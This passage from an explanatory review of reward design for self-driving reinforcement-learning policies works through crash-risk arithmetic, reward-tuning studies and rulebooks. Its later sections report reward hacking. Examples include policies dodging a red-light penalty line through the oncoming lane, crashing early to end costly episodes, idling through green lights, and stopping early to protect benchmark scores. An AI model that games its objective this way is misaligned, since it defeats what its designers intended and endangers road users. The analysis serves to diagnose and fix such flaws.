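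| roundabout in CARLA, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | fails the first check |
| lane choice in CARLA, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | fails the first check |
| town driving in CARLA, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | fails the first check |
| crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

Seven of the nine objectives give the crash a higher score than the parked car. One of the seven comes from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads. The −2,342 in the last row corrects the paper's −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The paper's value for p, 0.9617, fits the full formula.

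The roundabout objective comes from the work by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka that Tang and colleagues took f1 from. In the version Knox and colleagues describe, a collision subtracts 10 points and the speed reward adds 10 points for every metre driven, so a crash cancels the reward for one metre of driving. With f1's penalty of 200 instead, a crash halfway would still score 411.5, against −50 for staying parked. The penalty would have to exceed 661.5 just to pass the first check.

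Two of the seven also penalize leaving the lane or road far more than crashing. The 2018 town-driving objective deducts 100 points at every step, or 1,000 a second, for overlapping the oncoming lane, but only a single 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. The 2017 objective deducts 2 points for driving fully onto the sidewalk and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. In both, the main deterrent to crashing is that the drive ends and the car earns no more points. That deterrent is weak when the alternative is to stay parked and earn nothing.

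The junction objective passes the first check. It gives −10 for a collision, +1 for getting across, and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and scores 0.8, while a car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of a safe crossing, p, is 0.8349, so the objective accepts a crash in about one crossing in six. For a 20-metre crossing, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

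This figure may be too low for ordinary driving, because a 20-metre junction is more dangerous than 20 metres of ordinary road. But even if the car met just one such junction per kilometre and never crashed in between, the figure would rise to only about 5.6 km.

The accepted crash risk also depends on settings other than the weights. The same paper used a 60-second limit for junctions with a blocked view. With that limit and nothing else changed, a waiting car would score −3, and the accepted distance between crashes would fall from 110 metres to about 50. A longer time limit increases the penalty for waiting, so a risky crossing scores better by comparison. Yet only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode.

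To compare the objectives with human driving, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-reported crash, then divided by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Even the strictest of the nine objectives accepts a crash every 1.02 km, which is 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers crash. These ratios imply roughly 2,000 km per crash for drunk teenagers and 75,000 km for sober ones. Because the law forbids drunk teenagers to drive but allows sober ones, the team treats the two figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society tolerates.

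### A reward from 2026

The surveyed objectives date from 2017 to 2020, but the problem has not gone away. Take the reward that Sisask and colleagues used in Tartu. (The arithmetic here is not in their study, and it leaves out the small terms for comfort and lane position.) A drive can earn up to 2 points from waypoints. With the collision weight at its maximum of 1, a car that hits another vehicle at 10 metres per second loses 2 points. If this happens halfway, the car has earned 1 point and finishes on −1, so the equation becomes:

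0 = 2p − (1 − p)

This gives p = 1/3, or two crashes for every completed drive. The longest episodes last 40 seconds, so at this speed a crash every 400 metres is acceptable under the objective. With a collision weight of 0.5, the crashed drive scores 0, the same as a parked car. About half the cars draw a lower weight, and all of those fail the first check.

The indifference point is the worst crash record at which driving still scores better than parking. It doesn't mean that cars trained this way crash every 400 metres, because a car usually scores higher by driving well. Even a small penalty is enough when the car can avoid a crash without losing other rewards. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained, for instance, drove well with a collision penalty of only 0.75.

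The size of the crash penalty matters when driving more safely means covering less distance. If the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 for a crash, one extra percentage point of crash risk lowers its expected score by 1 point. Taking a gap in traffic at that extra risk would still raise the expected score if it let the car cover two more kilometres before its time ran out. With a penalty of 829,000, the same two kilometres would justify an extra risk of only about one in 400,000.

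### Won't a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to realistic collision penalties. Under such a penalty, an untrained policy may never get past freezing, a problem that Cornelisse and colleagues warn of even with mild penalties. On this view, the penalty must be low for the car to gather enough experience to improve.

The example objective shows how strong the objection is. At 1 point per kilometre, a car that crashes every d kilometres earns d points between crashes and then loses C, so driving gives a net gain only if d is greater than C. A beginner that crashes every 100 metres gains from driving only if the penalty is below 0.1. The penalty for a human-like standard is more than eight million times larger than that.

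Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, perhaps one trained by imitation. Alternatively, the designer can fix the true penalty in advance, begin training with a much smaller one and raise it as the car improves. The smaller penalty only guides early training and is gone before training ends, so it cannot change which finished policy scores best. More broadly, they argue that the right training penalty depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the amount of risk people will accept does not. A designer who uses one number for both has probably chosen it to suit training rather than to reflect acceptable risk.

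This seems right in principle, but the survey did not test it and lists a demonstration as future work. One practical difficulty is that good drivers rarely crash. A policy that crashed at the average American rate would have to drive 829,000 simulated kilometres for each crash it could learn from. That would have been a serious obstacle in 2021, but it is less of one now, since Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres would include about 1,900 crashes at that rate.

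### Where the numbers came from

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they chose their objectives, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This tends to remove faults that show up in the test drives, but it doesn't protect against faults that would appear on other roads, with another algorithm, or after longer training.

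Guidance terms were nearly as common, appearing in 13 of the 19 papers and arguably in two more. In at least eight of the 13, these terms penalised a car for straying from the lane's centre, touching a lane boundary, entering the oncoming lane or changing lanes at all. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the closely studied papers stated which terms measured wanted outcomes and which were there only to help training. In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) added that all ten objectives omitted something from a list of things that matter in driving, which includes fuel, the law and the passengers' experience. They call that exercise highly subjective.

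In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people tune rewards. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps it spends fed. A reward for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

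The team trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. If some rewards were better regardless of the setting, the two rankings would agree. The agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. One reward produced roughly 87,000 to 102,000 fed steps over a training run with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. In a smaller comparison of 107 rewards across four learning algorithms, the agreement was between −0.08 and 0.25.

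Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same task. In 53 per cent of cases, the behaviour that scored highest under the submitted reward was not the best behaviour for the task, at least when food and water were far apart. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the highest-scoring agent would have stayed at the water and drunk indefinitely.

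Roughly this reasoning was described by 83 per cent of participants: they ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent collects these numbers again at every step. The objectives that fail the parked-car check seem to reflect the same mistake. A crash at −10 is correctly ranked below a good step at +5, but a hundred good steps add up to +500, which far outweighs the crash. Adding up the numbers over whole drives, as Knox and colleagues do, is a direct remedy.

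The study also reports that 68 per cent of the 22 participants it could assess had overfitted their rewards, meaning that the reward suited one training setup and failed in others. The team discarded each participant's own algorithm and tested the rewards on three standard ones. It counted a reward as overfitted if any earlier attempt by the same person did much better on any of the three. The result shows that a reward deserves little trust outside the setup in which someone tuned it, but the figure is weaker than it sounds because each participant had several ways to fail. The study also used only one grid world, and everybody knew its true score. Driving has no agreed true score, which probably makes tuning harder.

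### Tools for checking the weights

Tuning weights by trial and error depends on which roads the designer tries. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a tool that proposes the next test road to a designer tuning driving weights. It did better than picking roads at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. In one case it chose a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles, where the tuned weights led the car to crash. The comparison used simulated designers whose true weights the researchers had fixed in advance, so it shows that the search works but doesn't measure how much it helps people.

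A newer tool extends the parked-car check to many drives at once. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well an objective's ranking of drives matches a person's. The person looks at pairs of drives and picks the better of each. The coefficient is then:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P counts the pairs that the objective and the person order the same way, and Q counts those they order oppositely. X counts the pairs that tie only under the objective, and Y counts those that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose a person ranks a completed drive above a parked car and a parked car above a crash. An objective that also ranks the completed drive first, but puts the crash above the parked car, agrees with the person on two pairs and disagrees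 on one, so it scores 1/3. Seven of the nine surveyed objectives would get that score.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people tune weights. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a craft on a pad. All of them could see how their weights scored each pair of sample landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The six who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower, but adjusted their weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

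The groups were very small. The standard error for the group of five is also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. One more success in that group would have changed the result considerably.

A more basic limit for crash risk is that, when people compare single drives, the coefficient records only their order. The junction objective ranks the completed drive, the parked car and the crash correctly, so it scores a perfect 1 even though it accepts a crash every 110 metres. To detect this, someone would have to compare the parked car with a record of many drives, such as 1,000 km with one crash. The original version allows this comparison because it also covers preferences between distributions of drives. But *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that the coefficient can mislead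 a designer if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe, and few people have a settled view on whether one crash in 80,000 km is acceptable.

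## How do policies score well while driving badly?

The parked-car check relies on imagined drives, but the objective can also be checked against real drives by trained policies. Training favours whatever behaviour scores best under the formula, including behaviour that nobody had in mind when writing it. A loophole is behaviour that scores well under the objective but is not what the designer wanted, also known in the literature as reward hacking or specification gaming.

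In the best-known case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing computer game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players. Driving policies have exploited flaws in their objectives in several other ways, and fixing one flaw often doesn't fix another.

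### A red light across one lane

When Sisask and colleagues tested their Tartu policy on CARLA routes, it often ran red lights. They watched recordings of 110 violations and found that in about 16 per cent of them, the car had avoided the penalty it learned from in training. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises any car that touches the line while the light is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the car pulled into that lane, went around the line and crossed the junction on red.

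This could raise a policy's score because, at the maximum weights, which the team used for testing, the penalty for touching a red line is 1 point. The penalty for driving against the direction of a lane is about 0.025 points a step, or about 0.5 points for two seconds on the wrong side. Waiting for green has no direct penalty, but it delays waypoints worth 0.25 points each, so a brief detour can also score better than waiting.

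Most of the other violations came from a difference in how the two simulators define running a red light. In about 84 per cent of the 110, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed to red. The Tartu simulator, where the policy was trained, doesn't penalise this, but CARLA, where it was tested, does if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. Both kinds of case add to the same violation count, and the team could tell them apart only by watching the recordings.

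A policy will not necessarily exploit a loophole in the formula. Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way as the Tartu policy, but Gigaflow's violation rate on CARLA's testing routes was 0.01, compared with 2.20 for the Tartu policy. They do not explain the difference.

### Stop signs and pedestrians

At stop signs the policy had no penalty to dodge. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are far more common there, so the team chose not to penalise a car for driving over these lines. CARLA does penalise it, and the team watched 117 of the resulting violations:

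| What happened at the stop sign | Share |
|---|---|
| no other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

The policy had learned to stop for vehicles and to ignore signs. To check this, the team set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters, even though it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in one of the 63 encounters.

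The policy's clean record depends on it controlling both cars, as in self-play, so that they could coordinate who went first without any sign. In CARLA, where other software drives the surrounding traffic, two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

Yielding to pedestrians had no reward of its own either. In 64 scenarios with a person waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39 per cent. When the person was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove in front of them in 15 per cent and passed behind them in 71 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which brings the total to 85 per cent. That is generous, since a car that steers behind someone on a crosswalk avoids a collision but does not give way as most drivers would understand it. One would expect this result from an objective that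 discourages collisions but does not include who has priority.

### Crashing to end the drive

Suppose a car loses 0.1 points at every step because it cannot stay close to the lane centre, and loses 5 points if it crashes, which ends the drive. If it drives for 200 steps without crashing, it loses 20 points. If it crashes at step 10, it loses 1 point for the ten steps and 5 for the crash, or 6 in all, so it scores better by crashing.

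*Rewards*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simple and widely used driving simulator highway-env, says that most of the simulator's tasks forbid negative rewards because they may lead an agent to cause a collision and end the episode early. The simulator instead rescales every reward to lie between 0 and 1. *Rewards* justifies this by stating that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but that is true only when the policy cannot change the length of the episode. Here a crash shortens the episode, which is why negative rewards can encourage crashing and why rescaling can prevent it. In the example above, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the total for the full drive from −20 to 0 and for the early crash from −6 to −5, so the full drive now scores higher.

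*Reward Redesign*, the write-up of a small software project, describes an agent that learned to crash early. The project trained the agent to keep a car at a steady speed and gap in a ring of traffic. The reward was never positive and averaged about −0.5 a step, so the losses over an episode of 5,000 steps totalled about 2,500 points. A collision carried a penalty of 1 point and ended the episode, so crashing at step 100 avoided a loss of more than 2,400 points. The project is obscure and gives no crash rates, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt that the reward caused the behavior.

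According to the write-up, no fixed collision penalty can reliably remove the incentive to crash early, because the penalty required grows with the length of the episode. That holds when later losses count in full. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loss of 0.5 per step can never total more than 50 points, however long the drive. A collision penalty above 50 would have removed the incentive at that setting, but the project used a penalty of 1.

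### A car that kept to the middle

A guidance term can also become a goal in itself. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in a realistic rally game on 29.6 kilometres of coastal, mountain and snow tracks. An earlier reward had used only the car's speed and the angle between its heading and the road. Under that reward the car could slide along the guard rail without loss, because the rail runs in the same direction as the road. The team added a term for the distance from the middle of the road:

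reward = v × (cos α − d)

Here v is the speed, α the angle and d the distance from the middle. The term worked as a fix for sliding along the rail. In a comparison on one track, hits fell from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre, and the average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 kilometres an hour.

But the car now stayed in the middle even in bends, where a racing driver would cut to the inside. The formula lowers the reward for taking the inside line. With d at 0.2, a car that points straight along the road has to go 25 per cent faster than one in the middle to earn the same reward per step. With d at 0.5, it has to go twice as fast, and at 1 or above, no speed is enough.

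Jaritz and colleagues blame both the network's lack of anticipation and the car's tendency to stay central, but their experiments cannot separate the two. They also tried a reward that penalised distance only beyond the edge of the road, which would have left the car free to choose its line. This led to fewer hits than the earlier reward, but it did worst of the three versions that used distance, probably because a flat reward gives the learning algorithm less to follow. Removing the incentive to stay central therefore allowed more freedom but made learning harder. They do not report whether the car began to cut its bends.

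### Waiting at a green light

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue that driving rewards should contain far fewer such hints. They first retrained Roach, a well-known CARLA policy whose reward adds up terms for the right speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights tend to stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red.

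With illustrative durations of 30 seconds for red and 5 for green, a car that never moves earns the full speed reward during red and none during green. It still collects 86 per cent of the maximum, with little risk of a crash. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped behaving this way, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached a green light. In one recorded case the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after passing it.

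The team's replacement rewards progress and little else:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

A car can earn at most 100 points for completing a route, and it earns nothing while standing at a light. Faults such as speeding reduce the reward through penalty factors between 0 and 1. A collision, a red-light violation or leaving the drivable area ends the drive. The final penalty is 1 point if the drive ends with a collision or a red-light violation, and zero otherwise.

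Jaeger and colleagues trained policies under both rewards with two settings of the batch size, the number of simulated steps that go into each adjustment of the network. The results are CARLA driving scores out of 100:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, cars trained on Roach's reward did not drive at all on many routes, since a stationary car keeps a good position and heading. The simple reward did worse with the small batch and better with the large one. At its best setting it led by only 4 points, and repeated training runs varied by 3 to 7, so on this evidence simplicity alone helped little. Its advantage is that it works with large batches, which make it practical to train on much more data. After 300 million steps, CaRL scored 64, against 22 for Roach with its original training settings and 62 for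 the best imitation policy. A rule-based planner that knew in advance which hazards were coming scored 73. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach also reflects 30 times as much data, a wider view of the road and better training settings, which alone had raised Roach's score to 34.

CaRL needed a road term because without one the car ignored lanes. The term is one of its penalty factors, and it falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 on the lane marking. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, CaRL had to exempt the first half metre from the centre, because cars parked at the roadside can make the exact centre a poor place to drive.

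The rules for ending a drive also determine what the car does in the verge example. If the car swerves onto the grass, the drive ends and it loses all the route points it could still have earned. If it brakes, it has a one-in-five chance of losing those points and 1 more. Braking scores better whenever more than a quarter of a point remains, which is the case until the last 2.5 metres of a one-kilometre route. The car would therefore almost never leave the road, even with a final penalty of zero for doing so.

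### Stopping to protect the score

Benchmarks are objectives too, and people tune policies to them. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public contest run on the simulator, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for infractions. Under the older CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed number. The current CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* use a different factor:

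P = 1 / (1 + the sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

| Infraction | Version 2.0: multiply by | Version 2.1: coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The CARLA Leaderboard's organisers changed the scoring formula because it rewarded stopping early. According to the Leaderboard, driving on could risk losing more points than standing still, so entrants competed to find the best moment to stop.

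A simulation by Jaeger and colleagues shows how strong the incentive to stop early was. Their simulated policy meets 90 dangerous situations on a route, handles each correctly 84 per cent of the time and always reaches the end. Each failure multiplied the score by 0.65, and the policy averaged 14 failures and a score of 0.6 out of 100. By the same arithmetic, a car that parked for good after 17 situations would average about 7, roughly twelve times as much, after driving only a fifth of the route. Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 0.60, the car does better to keep driving, because finishing scores about 11 and parking about 8.

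The new formula changes the incentive to stop much less for a car with a clean record. Suppose a car has completed 90 per cent of its route without a fault and risks hitting another vehicle if it continues. Stopping scores 90, while finishing with one collision scores 58.8, compared with 60 under the old rules. Provided that stopping brings no penalty of its own, it gives the higher expected score whenever the car estimates the chance of a crash at more than about 24 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before. A first collision with a vehicle now removes 41 per cent of the score instead of 40, but a tenth removes only about 9 per cent of what is left, instead of 40.

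A policy can benefit from this without any plan to stop. On one set of CARLA routes, the Tartu team's two networks produced these results:

| | Deep Sets network | Transformer network |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 52% | 80% |
| Driving score | 27 | 17 |
| Rate of vehicle collisions | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Rate of leaving the road | 2.61 | 0.04 |
| Rate of running red lights | 1.12 | 3.66 |

The Deep Sets network scored 10 points higher even though it hit vehicles more than twice as often and left the road 65 times as often. It ran fewer red lights, which explains part of the gap. It also got stuck or lost more often, and it could not commit infractions on road it never drove.

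Whether early stopping is a fault depends on what the score is for. In a contest meant to measure how far a policy can drive, a parked car provides no information. On a public road, stopping safely is the right response to a predicted crash. Under the parked-car check, a car that does so should score higher than one that drives on and crashes, so a formula that always scores driving on above stopping would fail.

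Leaving the road barely affected the score in the contest's first version. Under the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, distance covered off the road earned no credit, but there was no further penalty. In the verge example, driving over 20 metres of grass on a one-kilometre route would lower the score by 2 points. With the factor of 0.65 for hitting a static object, braking would lower the score by 7 points on average and swerving by about 2.4, so the car would swerve. The reward used to train CaRL leads to braking instead.

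### Repairs that hold and repairs that leak

When a policy has already found a loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend removing whatever in the objective encourages it. Designers often add a term to offset it instead. If Roach had penalised waiting at green lights, a stationary car at a red light would still have received its full speed reward, and crawling towards the light would have become the next best way to get that reward. Rewarding only distance along the route removes the reason to wait.

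Fixing one flaw in a reward can create another. Making every reward positive removes the incentive to crash early, but it also lets a car earn more by driving slowly, because a longer drive collects more reward. CaRL removes that incentive by capping the total at 100 points. The cap then caused a problem on nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had earned all its route points had almost nothing left to lose, and Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. They added a bonus of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps that the car survives, and scaled the route points down to 40 to keep the total at 100.

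The bonus also goes to a car that never moves, which now scores 60 points. This helps the objective pass the parked-car check. Under the original reward, it fails because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. With the bonus, the crashing car scores about 50 and the parked car 60, so the objective passes, provided the crash also comes halfway through the 15 seconds. The margin is thin, because driving would still score better on average than parking even if nearly four in five drives ended in such a crash.

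To stop cars running red lights in Tartu, Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This addresses the cause, because the existing penalty applies only at a line that a car can drive around. But as worded, the new penalty could also apply to a car that entered on green. The lights in their simulator change at random and may stay yellow for as little as half a second, so some cars would be penalised for an unpredictable change and might learn to hesitate at green lights, as Roach did. Penalising entry on red, whichever lane the car comes from, would avoid this.

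A missing term for stop signs is probably the easiest fault to repair, once the map separates them from yield signs, because the simulator only has to check that the car stopped at the line. Yielding is harder to define. A car may slow down because it is giving way, because the road bends or because the other driver has already gone. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and they suggest adding recorded human driving to the training instead.

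## Should avoiding collisions come before everything else?

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain can offset any loss. This is why, in seven of the nine objectives that Knox and colleagues examined, half a trip's progress could outweigh a crash. Some designers therefore avoid using a weighted sum, at least for collisions. The table shows how the main alternatives apply to the verge example, in which braking carries a 20 per cent chance of a crash and swerving a 1 per cent chance. The 5 per cent limit in the table is illustrative.

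| Form of the objective | How it picks a manoeuvre | Verge example |
|---|---|---|
| hard constraint on crash risk | lowest road cost among plans with a crash chance of 5% or less | swerves |
| hard constraint on the road edge | lowest crash chance among plans that stay on the road | brakes |
| constrained learning | fewest trips off the road, with an average crash chance of 5% or less | swerves in 79% of encounters |
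| strict priority, collisions first | lowest crash chance; the road only breaks ties | swerves |
| strict priority, road first | least time off the road; crash chance only breaks ties | brakes |
| multiplied gates | collision gate × road gate × everything else | brakes |

### Constraints and costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a standard cost for steering a car along a path:

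J = C₁ × Σ e² + C₂ × Σ |change in steering angle|

Here e is the distance from the desired path at each of several future moments, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler and lets the car stray further from its path.

Gerdes and Thornton make collision avoidance a constraint, so the car considers only collision-free paths and uses the other terms to choose among them. They give two reasons for not adding collisions as a third term with an enormous weight. When one weight is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the optimisation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. A sum also obscures the fact that no amount of smooth steering is worth hitting a pedestrian.

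Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, and the car still has to do something. This happens more often as the designer adds constraints. Gerdes and Thornton use a common engineering device called a slack variable. The constraint holds as long as a solution exists. When none exists, the solver replaces the constraint with a very high penalty for violating it, and the designer gives the most important constraints the highest penalties. They suggest ranking collisions with pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects.

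Weights are therefore needed again exactly when the two goals conflict. Suppose the constraints in the verge example forbid both any risk of a crash and any departure from the road. Neither braking nor swerving satisfies both constraints. With slack penalties of 10,000 for a crash and 1,000 for leaving the road, the expected penalty is 2,000 for braking and 1,100 for swerving, so the car swerves. If the penalty for leaving the road is 3,000, it brakes. The car still switches from swerving to braking when the penalty for leaving the road exceeds 0.19 times the penalty for a crash.

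In this scheme, traffic laws are mostly costs to be weighed against other goals. Gerdes and Thornton base their argument on how people drive. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked vehicle, use the shoulder to pass a car waiting to turn left, and exceed the speed limit by a few miles an hour. They weigh the law against safety, traffic flow and time, and a car that never did so would hold up everyone behind it. This argument concerns what other drivers expect, not whether a company may legally program a car to cross the line. Gerdes and Thornton also call the idea of a robot that systematically bends the law somewhat unsettling.

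They simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle blocking its lane:

| Treatment of the lane boundaries | What the car does |
|---|---|
| hard constraints, or a very high cost, on both sides | brakes and stays behind the obstacle |
| low cost on the left line, in a passing zone with no oncoming traffic | passes on the left |
| left lane too hazardous, shoulder available at a lower cost | passes on the shoulder |

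The collision constraint is the same in every row, and only the penalty for crossing the road boundary changes. The first car is safe but stuck, and it blocks the traffic behind it.

In these simulations the car has room to stop, so obeying the lane rule conflicts with continuing the journey, not with avoiding a crash. The printed cost function alone cannot explain the two passing manoeuvres. If e measures sideways distance, a car stopped on the lane centre has no path error and no steering, so J is zero, which is lower than for any detour. The car will pass only if the objective also penalises standing still, and the size of that penalty would determine how readily it crosses a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton name mobility as a goal but leave the full formulas to earlier papers on the controller.

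### A limit that becomes a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea during training. The designer chooses one quantity to minimise and sets a limit d on another:

minimise trips off the road, subject to crash rate ≤ d

A common way to solve this is to fold the limit back into the formula with a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

cost = trips off the road + λ × (crash rate − d)

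After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the crash rate is above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the crash rate is below d. Since λ multiplies the crash rate, it is a collision weight, which the designer sets indirectly by choosing d.

The verge example shows what value λ settles at. If the policy swerves in a share q of such encounters, its crash rate is 0.20 − 0.19q. To meet a limit of 5 per cent, q has to be at least 0.15 / 0.19, or 79 per cent. The policy will mix the two manoeuvres only if they carry the same expected penalty, which requires a λ of 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. It would always brake at a lower λ and always swerve at a higher one. At 5.3, the penalty for a trip onto the grass is 0.19 times the penalty for a crash, the same break-even ratio as before.

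It is odd for a car to swerve only four times out of five in identical circumstances. If the designer insists on one fixed response, the car has to swerve every time, and its crash rate drops to 1 per cent.

When traffic is more varied, the crash limit determines the weight λ. Suppose half of the encounters are as above, and in the other half braking carries a 6 per cent risk of a crash and swerving 1 per cent. A car that always brakes crashes in 13 per cent of encounters. To reach a limit of 8 per cent, it needs to swerve in only some encounters of the first kind, and λ stays at 5.3. To reach 2 per cent, it has to swerve in all of those and in 60 per cent of the second kind, where leaving the road prevents far fewer crashes. λ then rises to 1 / 0.05, or 20. If the designer sets the limit below 1 per cent, no policy can meet it and λ grows without bound.

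People can discuss a limit on the crash rate more easily than a number of points. But the limit usually applies to an average, so thousands of safe motorway kilometres can offset a reckless habit at one kind of junction. As an alternative, Selim and colleagues' offline method first caps how far the policy may depart from recorded driving on average, then sets a stricter cap that must hold in every case. Under the stricter cap, the car's plan, taken together with what the surrounding traffic did, must be at least e^−ε times as probable in the data as the recorded drive. With ε at 0.7, that is about half as probable. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so the team estimates the departure and uses the estimate to restrain training. The method limits departure from human driving, but it does not limit the crash rate itself.

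### Rulebooks

Strict priority removes the need to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a version that they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule assigns each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher the worse the violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less.

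Their first example is similar to the verge example. A car cannot stop in time to avoid an obstacle, and the only clear path crosses a double solid line. The collision rule ranks above the line rule, so the car crosses the line.

A designer does not have to rank every rule against every other. If two rules are left unranked, the rulebook does not determine which takes priority when they conflict, but engineers can rank them later without changing the existing priorities. Two rules may also share a rank, in which case Censi and colleagues allow the designer to combine them in a weighted sum. A rulebook that gave road keeping and collision avoidance the same rank would therefore again need the weights Wo and Wc. At the time, nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranks.

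Putting collisions first also leaves open whether all collisions should count the same. In one test, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted the same, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that path left more distance for braking. When the team gave higher priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. This collision was harder, at about 4 metres per second by a simple braking calculation, but the car was not at fault.

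### Do people rank driving this way?

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook against human judgement at Motional, another self-driving company. The team built 92 traffic scenes with several ways of driving through each, and showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of short simulated videos. The drivers picked the more reasonable video in each pair, making 40,560 choices across 1,682 pairs.

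Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these data. It ranks 14 rules, and those about the boundaries of the road are far apart. Staying in the drivable area comes third, after the two rules against collisions, so a car following the rulebook would swerve in the verge example. Keeping to the correct side of the road comes eighth, and staying in the lane is near the bottom.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd's verdict |
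|---|---|
| rulebook, with a small decision tree for pairs it cannot rank | 78.4% |
| learned weighted sum | 79.1% |
| random forest, a more complex learned model | 82.3% |
| median individual annotator | 84.1% |

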